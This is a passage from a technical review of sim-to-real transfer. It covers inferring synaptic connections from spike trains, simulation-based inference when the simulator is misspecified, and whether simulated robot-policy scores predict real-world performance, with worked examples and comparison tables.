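Sun and colleagues trained separate networks to estimate how strong each synapse is. These networks were more sensitive to changed settings than those that only detect connections, and pooled training improved them less.

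### A test on living cultures

The real test data came from Donner, Bartram and colleagues (2024), in *Ensemble learning and ground-truth validation of synaptic connectivity inferred from spike trains*. They grew rat cortical neurons on a dense array of electrodes and patch clamped one neuron at a time, using a fine glass pipette to measure the currents that entered it through its synapses. If a current regularly follows another neuron's spikes, that neuron probably connects to the patched cell. For three patched cells, a regression on these currents identified 26 connections among 131 candidate pairs. These labels are also inferred, but from currents inside the receiving cell, which a correlogram does not contain.

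The version of OmniConn trained on six simulated networks found 16 of the 26 connections and correctly rejected 100 of the 105 other pairs. It had no training on real data, so this was zero-shot transfer. Its accuracy was $116/131$, or 89%, but a program that never reported a connection would score 80%. Researchers in this field therefore prefer the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which uses all four possible outcomes:

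$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP\cdot TN - FP\cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}.$$

$TP$ and $TN$ are the numbers of correctly identified connections and non-connections, $FP$ is the number of false connections and $FN$ the number of missed ones. A perfect result gives 1, random guessing gives about 0, and getting every pair wrong gives −1. For OmniConn,

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{16\times 100 - 5\times 10}{\sqrt{21\times 26\times 105\times 110}} = \frac{1550}{2511} \approx 0.62.$$

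The table compares the published coefficients with those calculated from the published counts. The eANN, Donner and colleagues' own network, combines the results of six older methods. One of those six, the smoothed correlogram, tests a correlogram for peaks that rise above a smoothed version of it.

| Method | Connections found, of 26 | False connections, of 105 | Published MCC | MCC from the counts |
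|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmniConn, six networks | 16 | 5 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| eANN | 17 | 9 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Smoothed correlogram | 23 | 30 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| OmniConn, four networks | 19 | 25 | 0.483 | 0.42 |
| CoNNECT | 13 | 16 | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| GLMCC | 14 | 25 | 0.37 | 0.26 |

The published values for the four-network OmniConn, CoNNECT and GLMCC do not match their counts. Donner and colleagues averaged their scores over the three patched cells, which can give a different result from calculating one coefficient from the combined counts. Sun and colleagues may have done the same, although their value for the six-network OmniConn matches its counts.

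The discrepancy affects the ranking, because the four-network OmniConn is level with the smoothed correlogram by the published values but clearly worse by the counts. The smoothed correlogram is a simple, older statistical method that needs no training on simulated circuits. Either way, training on four varied simulations was not enough for OmniConn to beat it on real cells, even though OmniConn reached almost 94% accuracy on the unseen simulated network.

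Adding two more simulated networks removed 20 false connections but also lost three true ones. The six-network version leads the eANN because it reported four fewer false connections, though it missed one more true one. With only 26 connections from three cells, that difference is too small to establish which is better. A scientist who wants a list of candidates to check by experiment might still choose the smoothed correlogram, which missed only three true connections.

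The sim-to-real gap is larger than the difference between the 95% accuracy in simulation and the 89% accuracy on real data, because only the simulated test had equal numbers of connected and unconnected pairs. If the two classes are weighted equally in the real test, its accuracy falls to 78%, the average of $16/26$ and $100/105$, and the gap is about 17 percentage points.

One of the missed connections had a peak of about 2,300, while peaks in these recordings usually ranged from 60 to 1,200. Sun and colleagues think the extreme height reversed the network's response. If so, pooled training had made the network's dependence on peak height less harmful but had not removed it.

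False connections would be a bigger problem in a typical recording, where true connections are rarer than in this test. Endo and colleagues detected connections in fewer than 1% of the pairs in their monkey recordings. If 100 of 10,000 pairs were truly connected and OmniConn's error rates stayed the same, it would find about 62 of the connections but also report about 470 false ones. Only about one in nine reported connections would be real, compared with 16 of 21 in the culture test.

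### How DeepDAM uses unlabelled recordings

In *Domain-adaptive matching bridges synthetic and in vivo neural dynamics*, Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) chose the other option. They first trained a network only on simulated neurons with adaptive thresholds, the same type of model that CoNNECT's developers used. On recordings from mouse hippocampus, the network reached an MCC of just 0.61, compared with 0.62 for GLMCC and 0.58 for CoNNECT. Most of its errors were false connections.

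Their remedy, DeepDAM, is a form of domain adaptation, which means using unlabelled real data during training to bring simulated and real data into line. The network has two parts. A feature extractor $f$ turns each correlogram into a list of numbers, its features, and a classifier $g$ turns the features into an answer. In outline, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \underbrace{\ell\big(g(f(x_{\text{sim}})),\,y_{\text{sim}}\big)}_{\text{errors on simulated pairs}} + \underbrace{\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{dis}}}_{\text{feature alignment}} + \underbrace{\mathcal{L}_{\text{ST}}}_{\text{self-training}}.$$

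The first term is ordinary training on simulated correlograms $x_{\text{sim}}$ with their true labels $y_{\text{sim}}$.

Feature alignment begins by finding the centres of the simulated connected pairs and the simulated unconnected pairs in feature space. The program assigns each real correlogram to the nearer centre, recalculates the centres from the real data, and repeats these two steps until the assignments stop changing. The alignment term then changes the feature extractor so that real and simulated pairs of the same presumed class move closer together and pairs of different classes move farther apart.

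Self-training trains the classifier on the real correlograms, using the same assignments as if they were true labels. Because some of these pseudo-labels are wrong, the program leaves out any correlogram that is too far from its centre and uses a loss that limits how much a single wrong label can affect training.

A simplified example with one feature shows how this can succeed or fail. Suppose the simulated centres are 1 for unconnected pairs and 3 for connected ones, so the boundary is at 2. In the real data, every value is 0.8 higher than in simulation. Three unconnected pairs have the values 1.5, 1.8 and 2.1, and three connected pairs have 3.5, 3.8 and 4.1. A classifier trained only in simulation wrongly labels the pair at 2.1 as connected, and so does the first round of assignment. But the recalculated centres are 1.65 and about 3.4, which moves the boundary to about 2.5, so the next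 round labels that pair correctly.

If the real values are 2.5 higher than in simulation, the unconnected pairs have values from 3.2 to 3.8 and the connected pairs from 5.2 to 5.8. All six pairs are then nearer to the connected centre. Recalculating moves the connected centre to 4.5 and the boundary to 2.75, which is still below every value, so the program labels all six pairs as connected and trains on those labels. This kind of adaptation works only if the simulator is accurate enough for most of the first labels to be right.

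### How much of DeepDAM's score to believe

DeepDAM raised the MCC from 0.61 to 0.91. Results varied between random starts, so the team also combined the outputs of several trained networks, which raised the MCC to 0.97. For comparison, they tried domain randomisation without any real data, simulating 27 networks with different noise, density and size, which made the training set 16.5 times larger. This raised the simulation-only score by 0.11, to about 0.72. Using the 27 simulated networks together with adaptation gave a perfect 1.0.

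The main runs adapted the network to the test recordings without using their labels. This is legitimate if the goal is to analyse those recordings, since a laboratory always has the unlabelled data it wants to analyse, but the score does not show how well the trained network would work on a new animal. Sheng and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment eight times, leaving one mouse out of training each time. The MCC was 0.88, or 0.95 with combined networks, so little of the improvement depended on having seen the test animal. All the mice came from the same dataset, however, so this does not test transfer to another laboratory or brain region.

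The labels are a more serious limitation. The recordings come from *Pyramidal Cell-Interneuron Circuit Architecture and Dynamics in Hippocampal Networks* (2017), in which English and colleagues inferred connections from spike timing and checked them by triggering spikes in single neurons. Because the experimenter chose the times of these spikes, a response to them is better evidence of a connection than a peak in spontaneous activity. For the test labels, Sheng and colleagues made correlograms from the triggered spikes and applied two statistical rules for finding a significant peak, the original rule and their own more lenient version. The network received only correlograms of the spontaneous spikes.

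They scored DeepDAM only on the pairs for which the two rules agreed. These labels are more reliable, but the selection also favours pairs with clear correlograms. On the larger set of ambiguous pairs, DeepDAM's output matched the lenient rule more often, but nobody knows which rule is right for those pairs.

The reliable subset is also small, so a few pairs can change the score a lot. In a set of 20 connected and 20 unconnected pairs, for example, a single false connection would lower the MCC from 1 to 0.95. Sheng and colleagues calculated the standard deviation of 0.04 for the combined networks by repeatedly choosing five of the same ten trained networks, so it measures variation in training but not how much the score would change with other neurons.

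The journal eLife published the study with its reviews in January 2026, rating the contribution "valuable" but the evidence "incomplete". One reviewer pointed out that this part of the hippocampus, CA1, lacks the recurrent excitatory connections that make inference harder in the cortex. The same reviewer asked how poor the simulator can get before the method fails, which the team could have tested by treating a second simulator as the real data. The other reviewer noted that the study lacked a comparison with English and colleagues' own method. In their reply, Sheng and colleagues promised to test the method on strongly recurrent simulated networks, analyze when it fails, and add the missing comparison.

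### Whether the two studies conflict

Sun and colleagues emphasise varied simulations, while Sheng and colleagues describe the benefit of variety as relatively modest. Their results are compatible, because greater variety helped in both studies. They differ in emphasis partly because they have different aims. Sun and colleagues want a tool that works on a new recording without adjustment, whereas Sheng and colleagues retrain their network for the recordings they want to analyse.

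Their starting points also differed. Sun and colleagues' narrow networks came from circuits with almost no variety, so pooling could improve them a lot. Sheng and colleagues started with a large simulated network whose firing rates already resembled those in the hippocampus, and they varied only three of its properties across 27 versions. If the main mismatch was in some other property, adding more values of those three would not have helped much.

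DeepDAM scored 0.97 and OmniConn 0.62, but the tests were not equally hard, so these scores do not show that adaptation works better. CoNNECT and GLMCC were run on both tests, and their published scores were higher on the hippocampal pairs (0.58 and 0.62) than on the cultures (0.43 and 0.37). One likely reason is how the researchers labeled the pairs. A weak synapse can produce a measurable current in a patched cell without leaving a visible peak in the correlogram, so a method that uses only the correlogram cannot find it. In the hippocampal test, a pair counted as connected only if its triggered spikes had produced a significant peak.

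The best evidence for adaptation is therefore Sheng and colleagues' comparison, in which adaptation added 0.30 and randomisation added 0.11 on the same pairs. No similar comparison exists for the cultures. DeepDAM needs only unlabelled spike trains for training, and Donner and colleagues have already published their spike trains, so a team could adapt DeepDAM to those recordings and score it on the same 131 pairs as OmniConn.

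## When the simulator is wrong and the network does not notice

OmniConn and DeepDAM classify pairs of neurons as connected or unconnected. Scientists often need to estimate a number instead, such as the density of an ion channel in a cell's membrane, and to know how uncertain the estimate is. Simulation-based inference trains a network on simulations to do both. For each recording, the network returns a probability distribution over the hidden parameters, called the posterior. A narrow posterior should mean that the data leave little doubt about a parameter, but if real data differ from the simulations, the posterior can be narrow and wrong.

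### Learning a distribution instead of a single answer

*Simulation-Based Inference* (Deistler, Boelts and colleagues, 2025) explains the method with a thrown ball. The simulator takes a throwing angle, adds random wind and measurement error, and computes a distance. A distance of 13 metres could come from a low throw or a high one, but not one in between, so the posterior has two peaks. A network trained to give a single best estimate would tend towards the average of the two, an angle that could not have produced that distance. Averaging can likewise produce an impossible pattern of brain sources from EEG.

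To build a training set, a researcher draws parameter values $\theta$ from the prior, a distribution of the values considered plausible beforehand, and runs the simulator on each to get data $x$. Training then adjusts the network $q_\phi(\theta\mid x)$ to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim p(\theta),\;x\sim p(x\mid\theta)}\big[-\log q_\phi(\theta\mid x)\big].$$

The loss is low when the network assigns high probability to the parameters that produced each simulated recording. With enough simulations and a flexible enough network, the output approaches the posterior that Bayes' rule would give if the simulator were correct. After training, the network can process a new recording in milliseconds. An early application, *Training deep neural density estimators to identify mechanistic models of neural dynamics*, inferred eight parameters of the Hodgkin-Huxley model, the standard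 description of how ion channels produce a spike.

Kelly, Warne and colleagues (2025) point out in *Simulation-based Bayesian inference under model misspecification* that neither a low loss on held-out simulations nor passing the usual calibration test guarantees good performance on real data. The calibration test checks, for example, whether the 90% intervals contain the true parameter in 90% of simulated cases.

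### What misspecification means

Let $p^*$ be the distribution that the real data follow and $\Theta$ the set of allowed parameter settings. The simulator is misspecified if no setting reproduces that distribution:

$$p^* \notin \{\,p(\cdot\mid\theta) : \theta\in\Theta\,\}.$$

An exact Bayesian calculation behaves fairly predictably even when the simulator is wrong. As data accumulate, it normally converges on the setting whose simulated data are statistically closest to the real data, although Kelly and colleagues note that this setting is not always meaningful. *Simulation-based Criticism of Complex Biological Models with Neural Evidence Estimation* (Chatha, Bu and Zelner, 2026) states that neural methods have no comparable guarantee. *BayesFlow 2* (2026), which describes a software package for these methods, warns that a network's output on unfamiliar data can deviate from the simulator's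 own posterior.

This can happen because the loss does not depend on what the network returns for data that never occur in training, so training does not favor a wide posterior over a narrow one for such data. Kelly, Frazier and colleagues (2026) write in *Preconditioned Robust Neural Posterior Estimation for Misspecified Simulators* that networks that have to extrapolate to such data often return overconfident or misleading posteriors.

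### A sensor offset of one unit

Suppose a property $\theta$ varies between neurons with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a sensor measures it with noise that also has standard deviation 1. The two sources of variation are equally large, so the best estimate attributes half of each reading $x$ to noise. A well-trained network returns a posterior with mean $x/2$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{1/2}\approx 0.71$.

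Now suppose the real sensor reads 1 unit too high, and the simulator leaves this offset out. Every estimate is then 0.5 too high. The stated standard deviation remains 0.71 whatever the offset, because in this model it does not depend on the reading. The 90% intervals contain the true value about 82% of the time with an offset of 1, and about 3% of the time with an offset of 5. The error comes from the simulator rather than the network, since an exact calculation with the same simulator would give the same answer.

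Measuring the same neuron repeatedly makes the problem worse. A network trained to combine 99 readings would output a standard deviation of 0.1, but its estimate would be 0.99 too high on average. Yet these readings show no misspecification under the formal definition, because some parameter setting reproduces them. A neuron with a $\theta$ one unit higher and a perfect sensor would produce exactly the same data.

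Averaging readings from many neurons can reveal a mismatch with the simulator that a single reading would not. Simulated readings have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}\approx 1.41$, so a single reading of 1 is only 0.7 standard deviations from the simulated mean. The average of 100 neurons has a standard deviation of about 0.14, so an average of 1 is about 7 standard deviations away.

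Even this test cannot identify the cause. A sensor with this offset would produce exactly the same distribution of readings as a working sensor recording neurons from a brain region where the average $\theta$ is 1. For a reading of 1, the right estimate is 0 if the sensor has an offset and 1 if the neurons differ. The network returns 0.5 in both cases, and more readings cannot show whether to lower or raise that estimate.

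### Comparing simulated data with real data

A prior predictive check is the quickest test. The researcher plots what the simulator produces across the prior and checks whether the real recording falls within that range. The plots usually show summaries, or numbers computed from a recording, such as its spike count or average voltage. Deistler and colleagues warn that this can miss more complex discrepancies. For example, the height and width of a real neuron's spikes may each fall within the simulated range, even though no simulated neuron combines those two values.

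A density test takes such combinations into account. A second network learns how probable a dataset is under the simulator, and the researcher computes the share of simulated datasets that are less probable than the real one. A very small share suggests the simulator is wrong. Chatha and colleagues tried this on simulated epidemics in a population of 100, observed at ten time steps. The data came from a model in which people recover and become immune. At a 5% threshold, the test wrongly rejected this model in 3.6% of 1,000 trials.

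The test rejected the model in only 42% of trials when the model assumed that nobody recovers, and did no better when it assumed that the risk of infection doesn't depend on how many people are infected. It hardly ever rejected a model in which immunity can fade, probably because slow fading changes little in ten steps. That error would matter to a forecaster who wanted to know whether people could catch the disease twice. *Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent* (2025) found that detection also becomes harder when a model has many parameters to estimate.

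With many real recordings, researchers can compare whole distributions. A common measure is the maximum mean discrepancy,

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)],$$

where $x$ and $x'$ are simulated recordings, $y$ and $y'$ are real ones, and $k$ is a score that is high for similar recordings. The result is zero if the two distributions match, and it grows as the similarity within each group exceeds the similarity between the groups. Estimates from a few recordings are noisy. Chatha and colleagues consider this a serious drawback in fields such as theirs, where there may be only one pandemic to study.

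Researchers can also train a classifier to tell simulated recordings from real ones. Accuracy near 50% on new recordings means it has found no difference. In the offset example, the best possible classifier would be right 64% of the time, and a few hundred test recordings would be enough to distinguish this from chance. On raw neural recordings, a classifier might succeed just by detecting power-line hum, so a researcher who finds a difference still has to judge whether it affects the parameter of interest.

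### Fitting 955 mouse neurons

Bernaerts, Deistler and colleagues (2025) encountered this problem with real cells in *Combined statistical-biophysical modeling links ion channel genes to physiology of cortical neuron types*. They had recordings of 955 neurons from mouse motor cortex, each responding to the same injected current, and measurements of gene activity in the same cells. They wanted to infer 13 parameters of a Hodgkin-Huxley model for each neuron, including the densities of several ion channels.

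They ran 15 million simulations and described each one by 23 features, such as the number of spikes and the delay before the first. They trained the network on the about 7 million simulations that had a defined value for every feature. For each real neuron, they then ran the simulator with the parameters to which the network assigned the highest probability and compared the resulting features with the recorded ones, a procedure called a posterior predictive check. The distances in the table combine all 23 features, each measured in standard deviations across the simulations.

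| Source of the parameters | Average distance from the real neuron | Runs with an undefined feature |
|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 6.24 | 12.8% |
| Network trained with added noise | 4.35 | 2.5% |
| Closest of the 7 million simulations | 2.63 | 0% |

The standard network did poorly because the real neurons lay slightly but systematically outside the region the simulations covered. Real neurons were much farther from their nearest simulations than neighbouring simulations were from each other, even when the voltage traces looked alike. Bernaerts and colleagues added a parameter for how quickly some channels open and close, which reduced the mismatch but did not remove it.

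They then selected simulations close to the real recordings and added random noise to their features, with a standard deviation a tenth of each feature's own. Training on these noisy examples prepared the network for data just outside the simulator's range. The same change reduced the average distance from 6.04 to 3.78 on 4,107 neurons from the visual cortex. This is not strictly zero-shot transfer, because the researchers used the unlabelled recordings to select training examples.

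The last row of the table shows that the simulator could produce much closer matches than the standard network found, so much of the error came from how the network handled unfamiliar data. Even the improved network did not find the best available match. However, searching millions of simulations for each neuron gives only a single best fit, with no measure of uncertainty.

A close match does not prove that the inferred channel densities are right, and nobody had measured them directly. The gene data provide some independent support, because the activity of certain ion channel genes predicted the inferred density of the matching channels even though the network had not received any gene data. But this relationship would look the same if every inferred density were too high by the same amount.

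### Allowing for errors in the simulator

The added noise is a simple error model. In general, an error model treats each real summary as a simulated one plus a discrepancy:

$$s_{\text{real}} = s_{\text{sim}} + \delta.$$

Kelly and colleagues (2026) use a version that assumes $\delta$ is close to zero for most summaries but may be very large for a few. It calculates the probability that each summary is one of those few, which shows the researcher where the simulator is unreliable.

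O'Callaghan, Mandel and Gilmore (2025), in *Robust Amortized Simulation-Based Inference via Learned Error Models*, instead learn the size of the discrepancy from unlabelled observations. They tested this on four tasks in which the "real" data were also simulated, with a deliberate change, so the true parameters were known. In the tumour task they removed cells from the centre of the tumour, and in the epidemic task they moved 5% of weekend infections to the following Monday. The pendulum data were noisier than the simulator assumed, and the fourth task used stars from an unusual population.

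The table shows how well each method's stated uncertainty matched its actual errors. Zero is ideal, negative scores mean overconfidence, and a method whose intervals never contained the true value would presumably score −0.5.

| Method | Tumour cells | Epidemic | Pendulum | Star spectra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | −0.44 | −0.45 | −0.45 | −0.29 |
| Feature alignment | −0.44 | −0.48 | −0.39 | −0.24 |
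| Fixed noise model | 0.00 | 0.09 | −0.21 | −0.49 |
| Learned error model | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.01 |

As the epidemic result shows, a small reporting delay can make the stated uncertainty almost useless. On the pendulum, the standard network's estimates were more accurate than those of the learned error model (average errors of 0.06 and 0.09). But the network's intervals were far too narrow, while the error model's were somewhat too wide. The fixed noise model, which resembles the remedy for the mouse neurons, worked only where it suited the real discrepancy. Feature alignment, the general approach behind DeepDAM, was about as overconfident as the standard network. O'Callaghan and colleagues warn that alignment can change what a parameter means while making the predictions look better.

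The learned model needs more than about 100 unlabelled observations, and it relies on an assumption about the cause of the mismatch. In the offset example, the real readings lie further from zero than expected, and such a model would account for this by adding noise with a variance of 1. The posterior mean would then be $x/3$, with a standard deviation of 0.82, and the 90% intervals would again contain the true value 90% of the time. If the neurons differed instead, coverage would stay at about 81%, and the average error would grow from 0.5 to 0.67.

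Another approach is to give the data less weight. Sun, Nicholls and Lee (2026), in *Amortized Simulation-Based Inference in Generalized Bayes via Neural Posterior Estimation*, raise the probability of the data to a power $\beta$:

$$p_\beta(\theta\mid x) \propto p(\theta)\,p(x\mid\theta)^{\beta}.$$

With $\beta = 1/2$, the offset example again gives a mean of $x/3$ and a standard deviation of 0.82. Their network takes $\beta$ as an input, so a researcher can see how much the answer depends on $\beta$ without retraining, but still has to choose a value.

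Robust summaries reduce the influence of features that the simulator reproduces badly or that a few faulty measurements can distort. If an artefact adds 50 units to 5 of 100 readings, the mean rises by 2.5 units but the median barely moves. *Minimum Distance Summaries for Robust Neural Posterior Estimation* (Khoo, Prangle and colleagues, 2026) leaves the trained network unchanged and adjusts its input. It looks for the summary whose corresponding simulated data have the smallest maximum mean discrepancy from the real data. The method is designed for outliers. Switching to the median would not help with a constant offset, which shifts the median as much as the mean.

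Scientists can also put the error term inside the simulator. *Identifying multi-compartment Hodgkin-Huxley models with high-density extracellular voltage recordings* (2025) tested this on artificial data from a cell with two channel types that the fitted model lacked. Allowing random noise in the model's dynamics was enough to recover the membrane voltage accurately. The estimated densities of the remaining channels may still have been wrong, because they could have compensated for the missing ones.

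Repairing the simulator is the most direct remedy. *A Probabilistic Framework for LLM-Based Model Discovery* (2026) describes a search for better versions of a Hodgkin-Huxley model, using 10 real recordings. The results supported adding slow currents but left the exact combination of channels uncertain. An error model could have hidden this finding by absorbing the effect of the missing currents. *Unknown Unknowns* (2026), which discusses the same problem in physics, warns that mitigation can hide the signals researchers are looking for.

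### Errors that leave the data looking normal

Suppose the real sensor has no offset but responds half as strongly to $\theta$ as the simulated one, and its noise has a variance of 1.75 instead of 1. The readings still have a mean of 0 and a variance of $0.25 + 1.75 = 2$, exactly as in the simulation. No prior predictive plot, density test, distance or classifier would reveal the mismatch, however many neurons the researcher recorded. The correct posterior has a mean of $x/4$ and a standard deviation of 0.94, but the network returns $x/2$ and 0.71. Its 90% intervals therefore contain the true value only about three quarters of the time.

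An exact match like this is contrived, but errors in sensitivity do occur. In the retinal stimulation study, for example, the electrodes delivered current unevenly. O'Callaghan and colleagues acknowledge that every method depends on its assumptions about the discrepancy unless it has extra information about the true parameters.

Labelled real cases provide that information, because a researcher who knows $\theta$ can compute $x-\theta$. Over ten labelled neurons, this difference would average about 1 ± 0.32 if the sensor had an offset of one unit and about 0 ± 0.32 if the neurons differed. Detecting the halved sensitivity with similar confidence would take about 60 labelled neurons, because the researcher would have to estimate a slope from noisier readings.

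*Inductive Domain Transfer In Misspecified Simulation-Based Inference* (Senouf, Wehenkel and colleagues, 2025) describes how an existing method, RoPE, uses such cases. RoPE runs the simulator with each labelled case's known parameters, then adjusts the first stage of the network until the real and simulated recordings produce similar features. Next, it matches a batch of new real recordings to simulated ones and combines the posteriors of the matches, so a recording's posterior can change depending on what else is in the batch. The paper's own method learns the matching in advance from unlabelled recordings, so it can process recordings one at a time. It did as well as RoPE or better on the paper's benchmarks.

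More labels generally help. *Flow Matching Calibration for Simulation-Based Inference under Model Misspecification* (2025) found that errors fell as the labelled set grew. On measurements from a real wind tunnel and a real light tunnel, its new method had the clearest advantage when there were few labelled cases.

When no labelled cases exist, a network can be fine-tuned using a best-fit estimate instead. In *Scalable Diffusion SBI for Compositional Inference under Simulator Misspecification*, Zaballa and Hui (2026) had 940 measurements of a cell signalling pathway, from four cell lines, but no true parameter values, so they used a conventional best-fit estimate as the reference. Fine-tuning improved the network's predictions and generally moved its posteriors towards the estimate. Because the estimate guided the fine-tuning, this movement is not independent evidence that the parameters are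 right, and Zaballa and Hui do not treat the estimate as the truth.

An entire neural recording experiment can yield only ten labelled cases, as the paired recordings in anaesthetised rats did. Ten neurons recorded with one probe also cannot reveal an offset in another probe.

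## Whether a score in simulation predicts a score in reality

A few labelled neurons can reveal a simulator error that no amount of unlabelled data would. Developers can run an equivalent check on a robot simulator by testing the same policies in simulation and on a real robot, then comparing the scores. Predictive validity is how well the simulated scores predict the real ones. It matters whenever developers use a simulator to decide which of several policies is best or whether one is good enough to use.

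### Nine navigation policies in one room

Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, ran this check on Habitat, a simulator that had just been used for a public navigation contest. They trained nine policies in Habitat to steer a small wheeled robot to a given point, varying the sensors and training settings to get both good and bad policies. They then set up three arrangements of cardboard obstacles in a real room, scanned each in 3D and loaded the scans into Habitat. Each policy made 45 runs in the real room and 45 in Habitat, for a total of 810 runs. The real runs took about 40 hours and the simulated ones took less than a minute.

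With settings close to those of the contest, the correlation between simulated and real success rates was only 0.18, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Almost every policy succeeded nearly every time in simulation, but success rates on the robot varied widely. The correlation was 0.60 for a second score, which also rewards short routes, but 9 of the 36 pairs of policies still ranked in a different order in simulation than on the robot.

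One cause was how Habitat handled collisions. A simulated robot that drove into a wall slid along it, while the real robot stopped on contact. The policies had learned to use the sliding to take shortcuts. Habitat also measured each step as a straight line from its start to its end, so a slide around an obstacle could count as a path through it.

When Kadian and colleagues turned off the sliding, the correlations rose to 0.84 for success and 0.88 for the route score, and the number of misordered pairs fell to 5. For example, two policies had route scores of 0.81 and 0.80 under the original settings, but 0.74 and 0.58 on the robot. Under the new settings, they scored 0.70 and 0.44 in simulation.

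The improved correlations are probably somewhat too high. Kadian and colleagues tried 22 combinations of sliding and artificial noise in the robot's movements, chose the one that best matched the real results of these nine policies, and had no other policies to check it on. The real robot does not slide, which is an independent reason to turn sliding off. The best combination also left out the noise, as the contest had done. That is harder to justify because real wheels never move exactly as commanded. The team suggests that its noise model may not have matched the robot.

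They also write that policies that exploit sliding fail badly in the real world, but their averages don't clearly support this. The three policies trained with sliding averaged a real route score of 0.61, compared with 0.55 for the other six. The three were also trained without noise, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sliding. Still, in this room, sliding seems to have inflated simulated scores more than it harmed real ones.

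The sliding setting still causes problems. *What does really matter in image goal navigation?* (2025) reports that it remains on by default in Habitat. Researchers commonly turn it off, but the published code for one system, FGPrompt, trains and tests with it on.

### Three measures of agreement

Let $R_i$ be the real score of policy $i$ and $S_i$ its simulated score, with averages $\bar R$ and $\bar S$. Kadian and colleagues used the Pearson correlation, which measures how close the pairs of scores come to a straight line:

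$$r = \frac{\sum_i (S_i-\bar S)(R_i-\bar R)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (S_i-\bar S)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (R_i-\bar R)^2}}.$$

Spearman's rank correlation, $\rho$, applies the same formula to the policies' ranks (first, second, third and so on) instead of their scores.

Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, introduced a third measure along with their simulator SIMPLER. For each policy, the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) takes the largest real difference between that policy and any other that the simulator misorders relative to it. It then averages these values over all $N$ policies:

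$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{j}\;|R_i-R_j|\cdot\mathbf{1}\big[(S_i<S_j)\neq(R_i<R_j)\big].$$

The last factor is 1 if the simulator misorders the pair and 0 otherwise, so a perfect ranking gives an MMRV of zero.

Suppose three policies have these success rates:

| Policy | Reality | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.10 |

The Pearson correlation is about 0.91, mainly because C scores far below A and B in both columns. Yet a developer who trusted the simulator would choose B, whose real success rate is 20 percentage points lower than A's. The simulator ranks C correctly but swaps A and B, so the rank correlation is 0.5. A and B each contribute 0.20 to MMRV and C contributes 0, which gives $(0.20+0.20+0)/3 \approx 0.13$.

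If A's real success rate were 0.61 instead of 0.80, the simulator would still rank the wrong policy first and the rank correlation would still be 0.5. But MMRV would fall to about 0.007, because it barely penalizes misordering two policies with nearly equal real success rates. Li and colleagues wanted this property because small differences between real success rates are often noise.

MMRV also has a weakness, because it averages over all the policies. Adding seven policies that the simulator ranks correctly would lower it from 0.13 to 0.04, although the simulator would still rank B above A. A developer who only wants the best policy should therefore also look at the real-world loss from choosing the simulator's top policy, which is 0.20 in both cases.

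### Paired tests of robot arms

Li and colleagues tested policies trained on real robot data. SIMPLER reproduces the workspaces of two common robots. It places simulated objects in front of photographs of the real background and fits the simulated arm's movements to recordings. The comparison covered about 1,500 attempts. For six policies on three tasks with one of the robots, the average Pearson correlation between simulated and real scores was 0.92, and the average MMRV was 0.056. Ranking the same policies by their error on held-out demonstrations was far worse, with a correlation of 0.31 and an MMRV of 0.375.

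Three of the six policies were the same network at the beginning of training, 15% of the way through and at the end. Almost any useful simulator should be able to tell these apart, so the high correlation is partly due to the choice of policies.

In a better test, Li and colleagues made a prediction before checking it on a real robot. In simulation, the success rate of a policy called Octo-Base ranged from 0% to 29% depending on the colours of the robot's arm, while another policy, RT-1-X, was less sensitive to them. The researchers then covered the real arm in different gift wrapping papers, and Octo-Base was again the more sensitive of the two.

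Several newer studies compare simulated scores with scores from RoboArena, a benchmark in which many laboratories test policies on the same kind of real robot arm. *MolmoSpaces* (Kim, Pumacay and colleagues, 2026) uses a large collection of generated indoor scenes that are not meant to copy the places where the real trials happened. *PolaRiS* (Jain, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) turns short videos of real scenes into simulated copies. *RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) replaces the physics program with a network that generates video of what would follow each of the robot's actions. A vision-language model then scores the attempt from 0 to 5 based on the video.

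| Simulator | Real results | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|
| MolmoSpaces, picking up objects | 752 RoboArena trials | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| PolaRiS, six copied scenes | 20 trials per policy in each scene | 0.90 on average | not given |
| PolaRiS, all scenes together | RoboArena scores | 0.98 | not given |
| RoboWorld, 4,186 simulated attempts | RoboArena scores of 8 policies | 0.989 | 0.970 |

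For opening and closing doors and drawers, Kim and colleagues found positive correlations but had fewer real trials, so those results are less certain.

Most of these figures compare averages over many tasks, so they do not show that a simulator can predict success in a particular kitchen. Jain and colleagues checked each scene separately, with 50 simulated attempts per policy, and the lowest correlation was 0.81. In RoboWorld, the correlation rose with the number of attempts, which suggests much of the error in individual attempts averages out.

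Jeon and colleagues also edited the starting images to show places such as spacecraft, mines and disaster sites. The simulated scores in these places still correlated at 0.97 with the ordinary RoboArena scores. No robot was tested in such places, so this correlation is not evidence that RoboWorld can predict performance in them. The eight policies may simply differ so much in general ability that most varied tests would rank them the same way.

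Small choices in a simulated test can also change the result. In MolmoSpaces, the policy $\pi_{0.5}$ led its predecessor $\pi_0$ by 14 percentage points at picking up objects. When Kim and colleagues worded the instructions more like those in the policies' training data, the two scored within one point of each other. A developer comparing them would need to know how real users phrase their requests.

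### What improves agreement

A simulator whose scores correlated highly with real ones in one study may not predict how later policies perform. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compares three simulators using five recent vision-language-action models, which are policies that choose a robot's movements from camera images and a written instruction. The study includes 11,800 simulated attempts and 1,115 real ones, across nine tabletop tasks and four kinds of change: appearance, layout, wording of the instruction and unfamiliar objects.

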